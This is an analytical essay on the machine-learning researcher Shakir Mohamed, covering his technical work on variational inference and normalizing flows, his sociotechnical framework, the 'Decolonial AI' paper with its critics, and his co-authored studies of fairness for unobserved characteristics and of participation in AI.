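# Shakir Mohamed's decolonial and sociotechnical critique of AI research priorities

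## Who Shakir Mohamed is and what he means by sociotechnical AI

Shakir Mohamed is a South African machine-learning researcher and a research director at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He argues that AI research serves the values of the places and institutions that hold power over it. He calls for a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a technical system and the people and institutions around it as one object of study because each shapes the other. He and two colleagues made the historical part of his argument in a 2020 paper on decolonial theory, a field whose scholars trace present inequalities of power and knowledge to colonial history and seek to undo them.

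### Career

Mohamed comes from Lenasia, a township south of Johannesburg that the apartheid government had reserved for people it classified as Indian. In 2002 he went to study engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits). In the university's *Wits and the making of an AI global leader* (2026), he recalls encountering the full diversity of a changing country there for the first time, along with its tensions. He also credits the degree with teaching him to break down a problem large enough to be paralysing until he can make progress on some part of it. He later approached the social side of AI in the same way.

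After a master's degree at Wits, with a dissertation on classifying proteins, Mohamed began a doctorate at Cambridge in 2007 under Zoubin Ghahramani. His website gives the thesis title as *Generalised Bayesian Matrix Factorisation*. Matrix factorisation explains a large table of data, such as people's ratings of films, by a few hidden factors. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over those factors, while simpler methods keep one best guess. Related work from the same years, on exponential family PCA, extended a standard method for finding such factors to yes-or-no answers and counts. He then spent two years on a fellowship at the University of British Columbia and joined DeepMind, then a small start-up, in 2013, the year before Google bought it.

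TIME magazine named Mohamed one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023. Its profile, *Shakir Mohamed*, gives equal space to his early work on generative models and to the Deep Learning Indaba, the African machine-learning organisation he co-founded in 2017. In December 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) named him the 2026 winner of its $25,000 award for AI that benefits humanity. AAAI (2025) honoured him for "empowering communities worldwide to learn, contribute, debate, and shape how AI is used". He received the award in Singapore on 22 January 2026, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 award winners* (2026).

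In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Mohamed's post seems not to have changed, since Wits University still called him Director of Research on 22 October. His critique of who sets AI research priorities therefore comes from a senior employee of one of the companies that set them. He knows from the inside how such decisions are made, but his employer's interests may limit what he can say or do about them.

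### Variational inference and normalizing flows

Mohamed's main technical contribution dates from 2014 and 2015 and concerns generative models, which learn the distribution of their data and can produce new examples from it. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, worked with models in which hidden variables z give rise to the observed data x. Training such a model means raising log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the data. To compute it one would have to sum over every possible z, which is usually infeasible. They therefore brought in a second distribution, q(z|x), which a neural network computes from x as a guess at the hidden values behind it, and they trained the model on a lower bound:

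log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E_q is high when the model can rebuild the data from the guessed hidden values. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far q differs from p(z), the model's distribution of hidden values before it receives any data. The two sides are equal only if q matches the true distribution of z given x.

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through a chain of calculations to find how a small change in each parameter would change the result. Drawing z at random breaks this chain. If q is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the random-number generator returns a number, say 2.5, that no formula connects to μ. The solution is to draw noise ε separately from a standard normal distribution and then compute z = μ + σε. Backpropagation can then work through this formula, since z changes by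 1 for each unit of μ and by ε for each unit of σ.

Suppose μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and we want to know how the average of z² responds to each. The exact average is μ² + σ², so the right answers are 2μ = 4 and 2σ = 1. Draws of ε = 1 and ε = −1 give z = 2.5 and z = 1.5. Since the slope of z² is 2z, the two draws yield 5 and 3 for μ, which average 4, and 5 and −3 for σ, which average 1. (These draws happen to balance. Ordinary ones come out right only on average.)

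Diederik Kingma and Max Welling developed the same approach at the same time, in the work that introduced the variational autoencoder, as Rezende and colleagues acknowledge.

A difficulty remained with q itself. A plain normal distribution has one peak, and the true distribution of z may have several, in which case no amount of data or computing closes the gap in the bound. Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, passed a simple random draw z₀ through a series of K invertible functions f₁, f₂ and so on, keeping account of the density at each step:

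ln q_K(z_K) = ln q₀(z₀) − Σ_k ln |det ∂f_k/∂z_{k−1}|

Each determinant measures how much a function stretches the space around a point. A function that doubles a single variable spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. For a general function of D variables, the time needed to compute the determinant grows with the cube of D, and much of the paper's practical value came from choosing functions for which it grows only in proportion to D. *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review by Ivan Kobyzev and colleagues, credits Rezende and Mohamed, along with a separate group, with popularising flows, a framework that Esteban Tabak and others had defined from 2010 on. Mohamed later co-wrote another review of flows, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. The methods remain in use. Many image generators work inside the compressed space of a variational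 autoencoder, and physicists use flows to sample from complicated distributions.

His other technical work includes learning from partly labelled data (2014), "empowerment" as a measure of an agent's influence over its own future (2015), and models that generalise from one example or infer three-dimensional structure from images (2016). He also worked on implicit models, which generate samples but give no way to calculate their probability, co-wrote a review of Monte Carlo gradient estimation, and taught a tutorial on variational inference with David Blei and Rajesh Ranganath at NeurIPS 2016.

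He explained much of this to a wider audience in the "Trick of the Day" series on his blog, *The Spectator*. In *Machine Learning Trick of the Day (4)*, Mohamed (2015) treats the step from z to μ + σε as one case of reparameterisation, which means rewriting a statistical problem in an equivalent but more convenient form.

### What "sociotechnical" means

A model is good by the standard of the lower bound if it gives high probability to the data. Mohamed came to think this test was too narrow for systems that people will act on. Mohamed (2023) made the case in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where he had published much of his technical work. He called for machine learning with "social purpose", by which he meant that researchers should examine the relations between their field, the planet and each other. He defined a sociotechnical approach as one that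 attends to how technical and social considerations affect each other. It starts from the premise that "no technical system exists outside or independently of the social world".

Under this definition, a researcher has to broaden the range of considerations in technical work, but also narrow the social considerations, which can seem endless, to those a project can handle. This narrowing is another example of the engineer's habit Mohamed brought from Wits, and it sets him somewhat apart from critics who are content to show that a system has social effects.

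His examples came from weather forecasting. In north-east Brazil and in Zimbabwe, he said, scientists improved rainfall forecasts to help poor farmers, but bank managers used the forecasts to protect themselves and refused credit to farmers who would otherwise have received it. In Peru, better forecasts of El Niño (the periodic warming of the Pacific) and the prospect of a weak fishing season gave fishing companies a reason to lay off workers sooner. The forecasts were technically better, but they left the people with the least power to act on them worse off, because others could act first.

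These cases show that a more accurate model can do harm. Mohamed also describes a pattern in which better models lead to greater vulnerability, but a handful of cases is thin support for that. The keynote gives no figures on farmers' incomes with and without the new forecasts. Those figures matter because a farmer who is refused a loan before a drought also avoids a debt that the harvest could not have repaid. The Peruvian case is also less settled than the keynote suggests. Mohamed told TIME that the fishing industry often misread the forecasts of 1998 and sometimes ignored them, in part because the scientists did not know how to talk to fishermen. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. Clearer communication would help if the industry misread the forecasts, but it would only speed up layoffs at a company that was already planning them.

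Almost anyone would agree that technology and society affect each other, so it is fair to ask what the sociotechnical view changes in practice. Mohamed gave one example from his own work. A rain-forecasting system he helped build depended on dense radar coverage of the United Kingdom, and most of the world has nothing comparable. He concluded that the tool was not for the majority of the world's people and that he should make more modest claims about it. The analysis changed his claims but not the system. It would be a stronger result if such an analysis changed the course of a project, and the framework he proposed next seems meant to bring about changes of that kind.

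### The sociotechnical stack

Mohamed offered a first draft of what he called AI's sociotechnical stack. He borrowed the image from software engineers, who use "full stack" for the layers of programs, from database to screen, that make an application work. On the slides of the keynote, *Machine Learning with Social Purpose* (2023), the stack has four layers: research and innovation, deployment and commercialisation, governance and accountability, and community and cooperation.

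His research layer includes practices that many laboratories already follow, such as looking for bias in data, assessing fairness and environmental impact, documenting their work and reporting its limitations. He added the humanities and sociology, which he regards as a different form of technical expertise. On this view, sociologists belong on the research team as well as on the panel that reviews its results.

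Deployment covers privacy and consent, research ethics committees, outside audits, and red teams, who attack a system to find its faults. It also includes bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults, along with watermarks that identify machine-made content, licences and codes of conduct. Most of these practices put the company that releases a system in charge of checking it, or at least of inviting others to check it.

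Governance includes ethics principles, technical standards, certification, regulation, and evaluations that let people compare models. Mohamed also included labour rights for data labellers, programmers and delivery workers.

He puts much of his own effort into the community layer. It includes ways to involve people in design, such as citizen science and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and reach a recommendation. It also includes unions, grassroots groups and whistleblower protection, and at the international level, human rights and the United Nations' development goals. In this part of the talk, he said that work on AI safety is incomplete if it leaves out the people it is supposed to keep safe.

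He admitted that this layer is thin and that community input into AI research is minimal. By his definition, participation requires that people take part in the design, and that researchers tolerate disagreement and be ready to change what they work on. Hiring people to rate a model's answers doesn't count, even though companies collect a great deal of human opinion that way. Three years later he was still making this point, Wits University reports, by describing a "barefoot scientist" who leaves the laboratory to learn how the people science is meant to serve live.

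The stack is useful as an inventory. A team can go through it and notice that they have a red team and a licence, for example, but have never spoken to anyone the product will affect. But Mohamed didn't define how the layers interact, whereas in a software stack each layer has a defined way of passing requests to the next, and engineers know what happens when one fails. If a citizens' jury rejects a product that a company's auditors have cleared, the stack has no rule for whose decision stands, and in practice it would usually be the company's. This gap matters because his wider critique is about exactly that kind of power.

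He came closer to an answer in a memorial lecture at Wits in September 2026. He asked the audience to imagine an engineering graduate in 2046 in two possible futures. In one, she relies on advanced systems from elsewhere and has no real means of questioning them. In the other, research happens locally and communities' objections can change the work. According to Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026), the futures differed in whether people kept the power to decide, and the machines in the better one were not substantially better. This gives a usable test for any practice in the community layer, which is whether an objection can change the outcome.

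### Evaluation as a social question

Mohamed applied the same view to how researchers evaluate models. In *Elevating our Evaluations*, a talk at the 2023 conference on artificial intelligence and statistics (AISTATS), he covered progressively wider kinds of assessment. He began with likelihood, the quantity behind the lower bound above, and moved on to methods that combine expert judgement with proper scoring rules, which are scores that a forecaster can expect to maximise only by reporting honest probabilities. He then turned to fairness, impacts and participation. These wider assessments supplement the technical ones.

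Generalised empirical likelihood, a method Mohamed described in the ICML keynote, helps show why the technical kind cannot stand alone. The researcher chooses measurable features and calculates how much a model's samples must be reweighted for their average features to match those of real data. Suppose a speech generator produces ten recordings, nine in one dialect and one in another, while real speakers divide evenly. Each recording initially has a weight of 0.1. To match reality, the lone recording's weight must rise to 0.5 and each of the others must fall to about 0.056. The size of that shift reveals the fault. The calculation is exact, but it can reveal the fault only if someone included dialect among the features. Speakers of the underrepresented dialect would probably have thought to include it, but a team with none of them might not. Mohamed did not put the point this way, but it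 fits his claim that the experience of the people most affected by a system is a form of expertise.

In the September lecture, Mohamed called for an institute in Africa that would test AI systems under local conditions and publish its findings. According to Wits University's report on the lecture, he said the continent had no independent body of this kind for the AI already in its schools, clinics and courts. He said his own job at one of the companies that build these systems was precisely why the institute should be independent of them. He also wanted a national observatory to track where and when AI systems are deployed, and a public-interest laboratory, because he thought people cannot evaluate what they are unable to make.

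## The argument from colonial history: "Decolonial AI" and its critics

In the September lecture, Mohamed treated Africa's reliance on AI from elsewhere as a problem of power. He had been looking for a way to describe that problem since at least 2018, when he wrote a blog essay about calls to "decolonise" AI but could not decide whether the word was useful.

Following the South African education scholar Jonathan Jansen, Mohamed distinguished three meanings of "decolonisation". On a decentring view, scholars stop treating Europe or the West as the point of reference, so a technologist might work on local problems instead of Silicon Valley's. On an additive-inclusive view, they keep existing knowledge and add other histories and methods, provided that these are not left at the margins. On an engagement view, they ask where any body of knowledge came from, whose interests it serves and whom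 it leaves out. Mohamed thought the engagement view the most relevant to AI, but this was also a reason to doubt the term, since researchers in fairness, transparency and safety were already asking such questions under plainer names.

He also took seriously a warning from Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who wrote in 2012 that decolonisation "is not a metaphor". They meant that it is the return of land and life to Indigenous people, and that the word loses its meaning if people apply it to every kind of social improvement. Mohamed himself worried that talk of decolonisation could delay the harder work of changing institutions, and he asked for simpler language.

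Two years later Mohamed had made up his mind. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) kept the three views almost unchanged, but they now argued that existing work on fairness lacked history, and that any account of power in AI was incomplete without the colonial patterns that continue into the present. Marie-Therese Png was studying AI ethics at Oxford, and William Isaac, a colleague of Mohamed's at DeepMind, had done research on predictive policing. They distinguished territorial decolonisation, the end of colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which tries to undo colonial patterns in economics, language and thought, and said they meant only the structural kind. That makes their meaning clear, but Tuck and Yang had objected to this extended use of the term, and the paper does not discuss their objection.

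### From values to foresight

The argument starts from the philosophy of science. Scientists use epistemic values, such as internal consistency, to judge whether a claim is true. They also have contextual values, which are moral, social or personal concerns. Most philosophers accept that these can legitimately guide which research projects scientists choose and how results are used.

The powerful then decide whose values count. Mohamed and colleagues cited a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that selected American patients for extra medical care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need, and it turned away African-American patients at a higher rate than white ones. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the health systems that bought such tools cared about cost, and that concern had shaped what the algorithm predicted.

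Codes of research ethics require researchers to respect people, do good and share risks fairly, but they don't specify who interprets those duties. This is roughly how the paper differs from ordinary AI ethics. Mohamed discussed the difference in a TWIML podcast interview, *Decolonizing AI with Shakir Mohamed*.

Coloniality refers to patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlived it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano located it in control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues combined his idea with the distinction between a metropole, which holds power and sets norms, and a periphery, which is subject to them. They applied this distinction to companies as well as countries, so a technology corporation can be a metropole with the public on its periphery. They concluded that if these patterns persist, knowing how they worked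 in the past should help researchers foresee the harm that a new system will do. They used the term "algorithmic coloniality" for coloniality in algorithms and in the industries and policies around them.

The claims about values and power would hold without any colonial history, as the hospital algorithm shows, so the argument's distinctive claims are that colonial patterns persist and that studying them helps people foresee harm from AI. The second claim is less secure, because every case in the paper was already public when the paper appeared. A fairer test would be for someone who has studied the history to predict whom a planned system will harm, and how, and then to compare that prediction with one by someone who has not.

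### Three forms and five sites

Mohamed and colleagues divided algorithmic coloniality into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. They placed five "sites of coloniality" under these headings, each a present-day case of structural inequality that they saw as continuing a colonial pattern.

Algorithmic oppression means using automated decision systems to keep one social group subordinate to another. "Decolonial AI" gives examples including predictive policing in New Delhi, biometric identity schemes in India and Kenya, hate-speech detectors that mark Black and queer slang as toxic, and airport scanners that flag transgender travellers for searches. Mohamed and his co-authors wanted to connect cases that researchers usually study country by country. But several of these systems belong to independent governments that use them on their own citizens. The paper does not trace India's or Kenya's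 identity scheme back to colonial record-keeping, although a historian might.

Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the industries around AI take unfair advantage of people, often people who are already badly off. One form is ghost work, the labelling of data by low-paid and mostly invisible workers. Mohamed and colleagues grant that this work brings income and flexible hours, but they object to the pay, the conditions and the lack of support, and point out that many of the workers live in former colonies. The other form is beta-testing, in which a company tries an unfinished system on real users. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir tested predictive policing without public approval, and the surveillance fell disproportionately on African-Americans. Mohamed and colleagues compare this to the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. On their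 account, the periphery can therefore include communities within a rich country.

Algorithmic dispossession describes rules that concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. The site of national policy and governance includes the writing of AI standards, where a 2019 review of ethics guidelines had found Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America under-represented. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they thought it ignored their interests. "Decolonial AI" presents this as evidence of an imbalance of power, though the three countries did have enough power to refuse.

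The last site is international development, where donors and companies offer AI as a remedy for poverty or poor public services. The authors see a risk of paternalism and would have communities develop systems jointly with technologists. This site fits loosely under the heading of dispossession, because they define dispossession in terms of regulation and most of their criticism here concerns the design of aid projects.

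### Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya

Mohamed and colleagues' main example of beta-testing was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They wrote that it tried out its tools on the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, intending to use them later in American and British votes. They said that it chose these countries partly because their data-protection laws were weaker than Britain's, and that its work there interfered with the elections and damaged social cohesion. They called this a clear case of "ethics dumping", the export of harmful or unethical research to poorer countries or vulnerable people. On this reading, the company was repeating Britain's earlier use of its colonies as laboratories for medicine and science.

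Kenya's August 2017 election could not have been a rehearsal for Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union or the American presidential election of 2016, because it came more than a year after the first and nine months after the second. Only earlier work in Kenya could have served as one. Nigeria's election, in March 2015, did come before both votes.

Later evidence also weakened the British part of the claim. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, had been investigating the political use of personal data since 2017. It reported to Parliament about four months after the journal accepted the paper (ICO 2020). The regulator found that Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the referendum beyond some initial inquiries, according to Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says*. The commissioner also described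 the company's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", a phrase quoted in IIC's *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). If its methods were ordinary, the company had less need to test them elsewhere first. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee objected that the regulator's letter was narrow and answered only what MPs had asked. The findings about Britain also do not clear the company of what it did in Nigeria or Kenya.

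The charge of ethics dumping depends most on the company's motive, and the evidence for that is thin. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2018 book by Nanjala Nyabola for the interference, but they give no source for why the company picked these countries. It may have gone where the law was weak, or simply where somebody would pay. Political consultancies work for clients, and the paper mentions none. They also ask why the world took notice only when such methods reached Western democracies, which is a good question whatever the company's motive was.

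### Three tactics

Mohamed and colleagues proposed what they called tactics rather than a finished method. One is critical technical practice, Philip Agre's 1997 idea of building AI while continually questioning the assumptions built into it. It covers fairness, diversity and policy, as well as the question of whose values a "safe" system should follow. As an example, they cited work by Irene Chen and others, who used machine learning to study deaths and psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and type of insurance to find where care was unequal. The hospital algorithm had also made predictions from patients' records, but Chen's group used such records to examine the hospital itself.

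Reverse tutelage means the centre learns from the periphery. "Decolonial AI" takes the idea from historians who have shown that colonised people changed opinion in the imperial capitals by rebelling and organising. Its modern example is the model card, a short document that states what a model is for and where it fails. People affected by a system that scored online comments for toxicity exposed its faults, and its makers then documented improvements in later versions.

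Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, warned that reverse tutelage could repeat an old story of Western generosity, in which the North "allows" the South to take part. The toxicity case partly supports this warning, since the users found the faults but the company still decided what to repair. Mollema would nonetheless keep reverse tutelage, because the people a system harms see the harm first, and would extend it to any affected group, wherever they live.

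The third tactic, renewed affective and political communities, rests on friendship and solidarity, which "Decolonial AI" treats as neglected parts of anticolonial politics. In practice, it means supporting grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives or Mohamed's own Deep Learning Indaba. People need such groups to contest a system or have it withdrawn, because one dissatisfied user can rarely do either.

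### Resemblance and cause

The summary line of the three authors' response in a Boston Review forum was "Algorithmic oppression is rooted in the colonial project." This is a claim about causes, but most of the cases in "Decolonial AI" show only that a modern practice resembles a colonial one, not that it descends from it.

"Decolonial AI" comes closest to a causal account in its discussion of ghost work. It cites research that ties colonial activity to present-day economic inequality, and argues that colonial history also affects how well states enforce labour law. Companies can then move work to wherever it is cheapest. But an economist could predict the low pay from poverty and weak enforcement without knowing what caused them. The paper also mentions data labelling by prisoners in Finland, which their inability to bargain is enough to explain. Similarly, market power explains why rich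 countries and large suppliers write the standards.

Colonial history adds more when it explains something the economic account takes for granted. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the 2020 framework to software that turns speech into text. Colonial governments ruled partly through language, and the paper argues that software favouring colonial languages can extend that rule. The economic account also predicts that other languages will be neglected, since companies first serve the speakers who can pay, but it does not explain why English or French became the language of courts, universities and well-paid work in countries where most people speak something else at home. Colonial history does explain this, and it is compatible with the economic account.

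Comparing countries with similar wages and laws but different colonial histories would help separate the effect of colonial history from the effects of poverty and weak law. Mohamed and colleagues make no such comparison, so their cases suggest that harm from AI often falls where colonial harm did, but not how much the history adds to poverty and weak law. The answer matters for remedies. A country could copy a good data-protection statute from Europe if weak law were the only problem, but that would not be enough if the problem is also who writes the rules. Mohamed and colleagues warn that imported guidelines may not suit the countries that adopt them.

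Another objection is that colonial rule was physically brutal and data collection is not. Mollema replied that police forces and armies already use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, so a harm can be violent even if the software touches nobody. The reply is convincing for policing, but it does little to show that badly paid data labelling or the drafting of standards is comparable to colonial rule.

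### Doubts about decolonisation itself

Mohamed and colleagues concede that the terms metropole and periphery can reduce real lives to crude oppositions such as "the West and the rest". They also warn against grand narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. They propose adding other kinds of analysis, such as Edward Said's contrapuntal reading, which considers the histories of coloniser and colonised together. This may well produce better interpretations, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a case that doesn't fit one approach can usually be made to fit another.

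In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), the IBM researcher Varshney called the 2020 paper "seminal" and extended its argument to value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Varshney argued that a company acts as a colonial metropole when it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and trains them into a model that others cannot alter. Varshney proposed making models open so that communities can adapt them to their own values. One example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Kiswahili text and on questions about health and farming in East Africa. As an alternative to a single moral code, Varshney drew on Hindu philosophy, which has no one founder or book and includes schools that reject its oldest scriptures.

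In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about that step. They used Google's Gemini to generate 1,536 pictures of people with South Asian names doing everyday things such as eating, studying and working. In one picture, a person whose name suggested a low caste was cleaning near a banner that marked the area as a colony for that caste. Hindu gods appeared in the background of scenes that had nothing to do with worship. Singh and colleagues write that colonial administrators helped turn caste into fixed categories for the whole country but did not invent it. They add that some people in India already use the language of decolonisation to promote a worldview that puts Brahmins, the priestly caste, at the top. A tradition that is marginal to Silicon Valley can still dominate the people it ranks lowest. They advise combining decolonial work with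 opposition to caste, which the 2020 paper's own warning about binaries would support.

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a more general case in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts the word "decolonisation" for winning political independence, but objects to using it for ridding a country of every idea or institution with a colonial past. He argues that Africans adopted many of those ideas for their own reasons, and that the wider use of the word denies them credit for the choice. Mohamed and colleagues have a partial answer, since their additive-inclusive view keeps existing knowledge and they never ask anyone to give up machine learning because of its origins. But Táíwò's point about overlooking Africans' choices does apply to their account of Cambridge Analytica, in which Nigeria and Kenya appear only as places where a foreign company ran tests.

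Syed Mustafa Ali of the Open University, whose work on decolonial computing the 2020 paper cites, doubts the project too, but from the opposite direction. In his 2020 talk *Decolonising Computing?*, he admitted to "ambivalence, possibly agnosticism" about whether computing can be decolonised. He wanted critics to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Adding more Black faces to a training set, for example, makes face recognition more accurate, but if the police use it mainly in Black neighbourhoods, the people added to the data become easier to track. By May 2023, in *Decolonising Computing (?)*, he spoke of "increasing pessimism". He held that computing's link to colonialism is an accident of history and could in principle be broken, but that today's computing has a built-in tendency to expand. He proposed redistributing wealth and infrastructure and using less computing.

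This disagreement is deeper than the one over words. Mohamed and colleagues expect a wave of AI breakthroughs and want to direct it. They mention ways to reverse a harmful system, but they mainly propose building AI differently. They could reply that refusing to build leaves AI development to people who ask none of these questions, and that AI can expose injustice, as in the work on unequal care. That reply is plausible for systems that use hospital records, but much less so for face recognition used by a police force that already singles out one group.

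### Readers, and the company

The 2020 paper is also hard to read, although Mohamed had asked for simpler language two years earlier. Woodgate (2024), in *Decolonial AI*, summarised a discussion at the Data Ethics Club, a reading group whose members found some of the language about tactics "quite thick". They found metropole and periphery a good way to describe global power, and thought the tactics would work to an extent. They had more doubts about carrying them out, because researchers who take the time may fall behind less scrupulous rivals, and a product manager may control only a single button. They thought some of the pressure would have to come from regulation.

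RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) summarised the paper in a commentary on the top 100 pieces of research from 2020. *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023), an article in the magazine of the policy institute Chatham House, included the DeepMind researchers' tactics in a survey of efforts to decolonise AI. A reading group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, worked through the paper in May 2025, according to its slides, *Critical Science RG* (2025). *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) lists the paper among its references. Png later argued that anyone who designs rules for AI must examine their imperial legacies. Singh and colleagues endorse this position with their caution about caste.

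None of this shows that a government or a laboratory did anything differently because of the paper. Varshney and the speech-recognition researchers built on its ideas, which matters more than a citation, but this is influence on other scholars. The spread of model cards can't be credited to the paper either, because they were already in use when "Decolonial AI" recommended them. Better evidence would be a regulation whose drafters relied on the argument, or a product that a company changed or dropped after hearing it.

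DeepMind, which employed two of the three authors, is the first place to look for such a change. By their own definition, they were writing from inside a metropole, though under a disclaimer that the views were personal. By the time of the Mila reading group, Isaac was DeepMind's head of ethics research and Mohamed a director of research. The company evidently tolerated the critique, and both men rose there. This could mean that they gained a say in its decisions, but it is equally what one would expect if Mollema is right that institutions absorb radical criticism and carry on as before. "Decolonial AI" describes no DeepMind project that the argument altered. The most convincing sign of influence would be a change that cost the company money or delayed a release.

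## Studies of harm, fairness and participation, and their bearing on AI safety

"Decolonial AI" used history to suggest whom AI systems would harm. To check whether a particular system harms a group, a developer usually has to know which users belong to it, and for some groups nobody has that information. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem for queer people, including gay, bisexual, trans and asexual people. Mohamed was one of its four authors, all at DeepMind, and had given a talk called *Queering Machine Learning* the year before.

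### Fairness without labels

Most measures of fairness compare groups. Some test whether a system makes mistakes equally often for each group, while demographic parity tests whether each group gets the favourable decision equally often. Calculating these measures requires knowing who belongs to which group.

In an invented example, a filter for abusive language checks one harmless post from each of 1,000 users. It wrongly removes 19 of the 950 posts by users who are not queer (2%) and 10 of the 50 posts by queer users (20%). A developer who doesn't know which users are queer sees only the overall error rate of 2.9% and has no reason to look further.

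A medical model built to predict which patients would contract HIV, so that doctors could offer them preventive drugs, identified 38.6% of future cases overall, 46.4% of those among men and none of those among women. The researchers could discover this disparity because they knew each patient's sex. Research datasets often leave out sexual orientation and gender identity, so a similar failure for trans patients could go unnoticed.

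Tomasev and colleagues give several reasons why the labels are missing. Sometimes the people who designed a dataset did not think to ask. Sometimes privacy law forbids asking, or holding the answers would be dangerous, since a leaked list of queer users could lead to arrest or violence in countries that criminalise homosexuality. Identity can also change over time and between settings, so there may be no fixed fact for even a careful survey to record.

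A developer could ask for volunteers, but only some people will come forward. If 10 of the 50 queer users in the invented example volunteered, the filter would have about a one in nine chance of making no mistakes on them, despite its 20% error rate. People who feel safe enough to volunteer may also post differently from those who do not.

Guessing the label from other data avoids asking people for it, but can build stereotypes into the definition of the group and out people. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to guess sexual orientation. Critics found serious flaws in the work, but Tomasev and colleagues thought accurate models were plausible, especially ones that use records of what people do online. Police in some countries already use dating apps to find and entrap gay men.

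Other methods, such as distributionally robust optimisation, try to protect every group of at least a certain size without finding out who is in it. In a simplified version, a developer might guard against harm to any group that makes up at least 5% of users. In the invented example, the worst-off group of that size is the 50 users whom the filter treats worst. It includes all 29 who lost a post, so the developer would be trying to reduce an error rate of 58%. That is far above the 20% that queer users face, because the group combines queer users with people who were merely unlucky. The developer also cannot tell afterwards whether queer users are better off.

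Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, regardless of group, but someone has to define "similar". If the definition treats a drag queen's mock insults like real ones, a toxicity filter can meet this requirement and still remove the posts. In a 2019 study that Tomasev and colleagues cite, an existing toxicity detector routinely rated drag queens as offensive as white supremacists. Mock rudeness helps queer people cope with hostility, and Tomasev and colleagues thought that including queer people's views might have prevented the fault.

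They reviewed other people's research and tested no remedy, so their paper makes a better case that the usual measures fail than that any alternative works. They expected the problem, and any solution, to carry over to religion, disability and class, which datasets also often omit.

### What counts as participation

If nobody can measure a harm from the data, the people who suffer it become the main source of information about it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, asked what it means to involve them. Mohamed was again a co-author. They sorted participation by its purpose:

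- **Improving an algorithm.** People label data or clean it, usually without knowing much about the system it will serve.
- **Improving a process.** People join focus groups or test a design. They may change the product, but the company sets the limits.
- **Collective exploration.** A community sets the agenda and may decide that nobody should build the system at all. Birhane and colleagues found this rare in AI, where researchers prize speed and performance.

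Their case studies differ in the same way. The Data Cards Playbook, a set of templates and exercises for documenting datasets, gives participants fixed tasks. It may produce better datasets, but it cannot stop someone from using them in a system that targets refugees.

Masakhane, an online community for African language technology, had over 400 participants from more than 20 countries. They voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between collecting data, building models and judging the results. They produced 46 machine translation benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. But a company with more computing power could use this work to build a product and give nothing back.

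In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the recordings. They insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on the data and be the first to benefit from it.

Masakhane's members had at least as much say in how their project ran as the Māori speakers had in theirs, but the Māori speakers kept control of what their project produced. This suggests that ownership matters more than how meetings are run. However, the three cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often this is true. Birhane and colleagues also admit that benefits such as a sense of empowerment are hard to measure. Supporters of participation therefore have little evidence to offer a manager who asks what it achieves.

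In "Power to the People?", Birhane and her six co-authors also warned that participation can lend legitimacy to decisions that powerful people have already made. In the 1920s, British administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and could present this as local involvement. In 1969 the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein wrote that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim to have considered everyone while only some people benefit. Birhane and her co-authors were all working at Google or DeepMind, Birhane as an intern, so the warning applied to their own employers. They added that consultation by a company cannot replace democratic politics, because the people it invites have only the power it grants them, not a citizen's right to decide.

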